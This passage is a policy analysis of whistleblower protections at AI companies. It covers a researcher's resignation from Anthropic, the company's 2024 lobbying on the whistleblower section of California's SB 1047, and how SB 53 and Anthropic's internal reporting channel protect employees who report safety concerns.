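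Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He announced on X that he was leaving over irresponsible development of AI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity would have vested. The article's headline describes him as giving up his equity. He lost it under the ordinary vesting rule because he left early, which is different from losing vested equity for speaking publicly.

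Mills does not report whether Coxon signed anything when he left. Anthropic may not have offered him severance, since he resigned. He may also have declined an offer, or signed an agreement that left him free to raise safety concerns, as Anthropic promises in the RSP. An outsider could not tell which of these happened.

His case was also easy under that promise, because he was talking about safety. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared competitive pressure would lead companies to cut corners in future. A former employee who took a severance payment and then attacked the company's lobbying would be a harder test.

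Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly backed some of Coxon's claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, added that the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned about the danger. Both had jobs to lose, so their posts are fairly good evidence about Anthropic's culture, though not about its contracts. A junior employee might still feel less secure.

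A former employee could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing a recent severance agreement, as Nanda did with parts of his. The RSP commitment would protect them if they revealed that a non-disparagement clause existed, but it does not mention the clause's wording, so they might still need Anthropic's permission to publish that.

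## Going to the authorities: Anthropic's positions on California's whistleblower provisions

Since the start of 2026, California law has protected Anthropic employees who tell the authorities that the company is breaking the state's new AI safety rules. It also protects some of them when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no rule. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the bill that created these protections. A year earlier, it had asked legislators to narrow the whistleblower section of SB 1047 in a way that would have left out dangers that didn't involve a broken rule.

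### What SB 1047 would have protected

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan similar to the RSP. In June 2024, the bill's whistleblower protections, in Section 22607, covered only employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was not complying with the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). *SB 1047* also records Wiener's promise to keep working on the whistleblower provisions. By July, legislators had extended the protections to cover reports about dangerous models.

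Under the final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an employee could go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that the developer was not meeting its safety duties, which included following its own SSP. An employee could also do so with reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", even if the employer had broken no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines critical harm as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, or something equally grave.

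The final text counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on assessing or managing the risk of critical harm. It barred developers from retaliating against people who reported, and from using employment terms to prevent reporting. It also required developers to run an anonymous internal channel that contractors' staff could use. Together these provisions would have filled much of the gap in California's general whistleblower statute.

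### The letter of 23 July 2024

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would commit to supporting SB 1047 only if legislators made all the changes it proposed. Most of the letter is about enforcement. Anthropic wanted each company to decide what its SSP contained and the state to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe rather than penalties before one.

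Anthropic asked legislators to limit Section 22607 to employees who report false statements about a safety and security protocol or noncompliance with one. It also asked them to remove all whistleblower requirements that referred to contractors or subcontractors. It said its changes were not intended to limit existing protections in the Labor Code.

Anthropic thought the draft was so broad that it could encourage "spurious" reports, which might leak intellectual property or disrupt a company over issues with little or no connection to catastrophic risk. It read the contractor language as covering everyone from data labellers to food vendors, possibly hundreds of thousands of people, and pointed out that the Labor Code's existing protections apply only to employees.

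Even this narrower version would have improved on the law at the time. It would have protected an employee who reported that her company had skipped a test in its SSP, whereas the general statute probably did not. But since each company would choose what went into its SSP, an employee who thought the SSP itself was dangerously weak would have had no violation to report.

The concern about leaks is understandable, but it doesn't support the line Anthropic drew. Section 22607 protected reports to state officials, not to journalists or competitors. The Attorney General could publish a complaint in the public interest, but the final text required removing confidential information first. Anthropic was willing to protect a report about a skipped test, yet such a report could contain as many trade secrets as one about a danger the SSP had missed.

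One critic of the letter found it strange that a company might be free to forbid an employee from telling the Attorney General about a model the employee had good reason to think could cause a catastrophe. The critic saw a possible argument for Anthropic's position, which is that someone in a large workforce will eventually badly misjudge a model that everyone else thinks is safe. To address this, the critic proposed reducing the harm that mistaken reports can do. Another reader thought the greater danger was a company going ahead with something risky despite its employees' concerns. These replies are persuasive, because a report does not stop a release by itself, and officials can investigate and conclude that the employee was wrong.

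The same critic was more sympathetic to Anthropic's position on contractors, seeing substantial drawbacks and no obvious benefit in covering them. It is fair to object that a loosely drafted law would cover food vendors. But some contractors test models for dangerous abilities, and legislators could have protected them without including food vendors. The final text came close to doing this, although it also barred contractor companies from silencing their own staff.

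Anthropic argued that whistleblower protection should match the areas where the state could still act before any harm occurred, which it identified as false statements about an SSP. But elsewhere in the letter, it said the state could also act early on "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". By that reasoning, an employee who reported an imminent catastrophe should also have been protected.

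### The letter of 21 August 2024

Legislators then adopted many of Anthropic's proposals, including the removal of a planned state agency for advanced models, but left the whistleblower protections broad. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom, in a letter signed by Dario Amodei, that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among miscellaneous remaining issues, but gave no example of such abuse. It expected the burdens to be manageable if the state implemented the bill judiciously.

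The objection was therefore real but minor. It is also in some tension with another complaint in the letter, that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether AI companies followed their safety plans, because letting employees talk safely to the Attorney General is one of the easier ways to check.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

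### What SB 53 protects

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covered a public computing cluster and whistleblowers, and legislators added the safety disclosure rules later. In June, a group of experts convened by Newsom noted that a company might breach its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that policymakers consider protecting more kinds of reports.

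As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes part of that conduct illegal. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model above a set amount of computing power. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, or about catastrophic risk from their models. A breach now violates state law, so the general statute protects any employee who reports one with reasonable cause.

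Only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. The term means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide which reading is right. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing every year, so an employee who receives the written notice personally has some evidence that the company considers her covered.

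The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A large cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out would not count. LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate the potential harms precisely.

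A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause for her belief, as under the general statute. The law does not protect employees who disclose information to the public, even when the danger is imminent.

Developers may not make or enforce any policy or contract that prevents these reports, or enter into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by the general statute. A confidentiality agreement therefore cannot keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The definition of "covered employee" does not mention former employees, so it is less clear how SB 53 applies to someone who has left under a severance agreement.

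If a covered employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover legal fees and ask for an early court order. These protections matter more than the state's fine for retaliation, which LawAI says is at most $10,000 per violation.

### How contractors came to be left out

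An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors. Legislators removed this coverage late in the process, along with several other provisions, "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee noted that this would leave outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without whistleblower protection. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee.

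The committee did not say who had asked for the change. Its analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted amendments. Anthropic had requested the same exclusion from SB 1047 a year earlier, but that does not show that it was involved in this change.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the latest amendments. Its list of what the bill would achieve included "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of violations and of specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. The endorsement did not mention contractors, and none of the three areas where Anthropic wanted California to go further concerned whistleblowers.

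The table compares how the three schemes treat four reports to the Attorney General. It shows whether each scheme's own whistleblower provisions, or the general statute alongside them, would protect the person who made the report.

| Report | SB 1047 as passed | Anthropic's July 2024 proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee reports that the company falsely claims to follow its safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
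| A contractor reports the same | Yes, if the contractor works on the risk of critical harm | No | No |
| An employee reports a grave danger that breaks no rule | Yes | No | Only a covered employee, and only for a catastrophic risk |
| An employee reports an unrelated grievance, such as a lost promotion | No | No | No |

The last row bears on Anthropic's fear of spurious reports. None of the schemes protects grievances unrelated to safety. An employee could still present one as a safety concern, and SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" test would have made that easier than a test based on a written SSP. But the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe the risk was real.

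Anthropic's position matters most in the third row. Suppose a researcher finds that a model can help a novice make a pathogen in a way that the company's safety plan does not test for. The company has followed its plan and has not lied. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would not have protected her if she told the Attorney General. SB 53 does, if she is a covered employee and the danger is serious enough.

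### Did Anthropic's view change?

The bill moved to Anthropic's position on contractors and partway toward it on protecting people who report dangers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis of another version describes protection for any employee who reported a "critical risk", whereas the enacted law limits this protection to covered employees. Both bills left existing Labor Code protections intact, as Anthropic had wanted.

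Anthropic also changed its position, publicly welcoming protection for reports of dangers that break no rule, which its 2024 proposal would have excluded. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, representing other companies, still opposed that provision. They argued that existing law was adequate and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, particularly in research, where experts disagree about what is risky. Anthropic had made a similar complaint about breadth in 2024 but did not repeat it.

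In these documents, Anthropic does not explain the difference. When Amodei explained the company's "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, he cited rigid testing requirements that would go out of date. Most likely, SB 53's narrower wording removed most of the objection, and Anthropic cared too little about the rest to hold up a bill it otherwise liked. There were already signs of this in its August 2024 letter.

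### SB 53's channel and Anthropic's own

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet the definition of a large developer. But when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern, so its staff can reasonably expect the requirement to apply.

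The legal channel and Anthropic's RSP hotline partly overlap. The law requires a channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53's safety rules, while the hotline is for breaches of the RSP. If Anthropic breaks an RSP promise that its Frontier Compliance Framework does not repeat, it has not necessarily broken the law, though it might have if it also made a misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. AIWI asked what legal basis there is for protecting RSP reports, and part of the answer is that the law protects such a report when it also reveals a violation or, if it comes from a covered employee, a catastrophic danger.

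It appeared to AIWI that outside research partners and evaluation organisations could also use Anthropic's channel, although SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation. LawAI warns that a company that limits its channel to covered employees would have few people to suspect of writing a report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company to look for the author.

The law requires more follow-up. A developer must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, which matches the schedule of the RSP's board updates.

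The law and the RSP treat complaints about senior leaders differently. SB 53 exempts the company from having to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, but still allows the company to do so. The RSP sends a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. Neither rule guarantees that an accused executive won't see the report.

The two channels also have different thresholds. A covered employee can use the legal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports a sincere but poorly supported suspicion and her name gets out, she may have no claim under SB 53. If her report concerned the RSP, she would then depend on Anthropic's own promise not to retaliate.

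Anthropic cannot use the provision on external reports in its internal policy to make covered employees report internally first, because SB 53 bars any policy that prevents them from going directly to the Attorney General. From January 2027, the Attorney General must give legislators and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the reports received from covered employees. These annual reports should give outsiders a first indication of how much AI companies' staff use this route, though they may not show which companies those staff work for.
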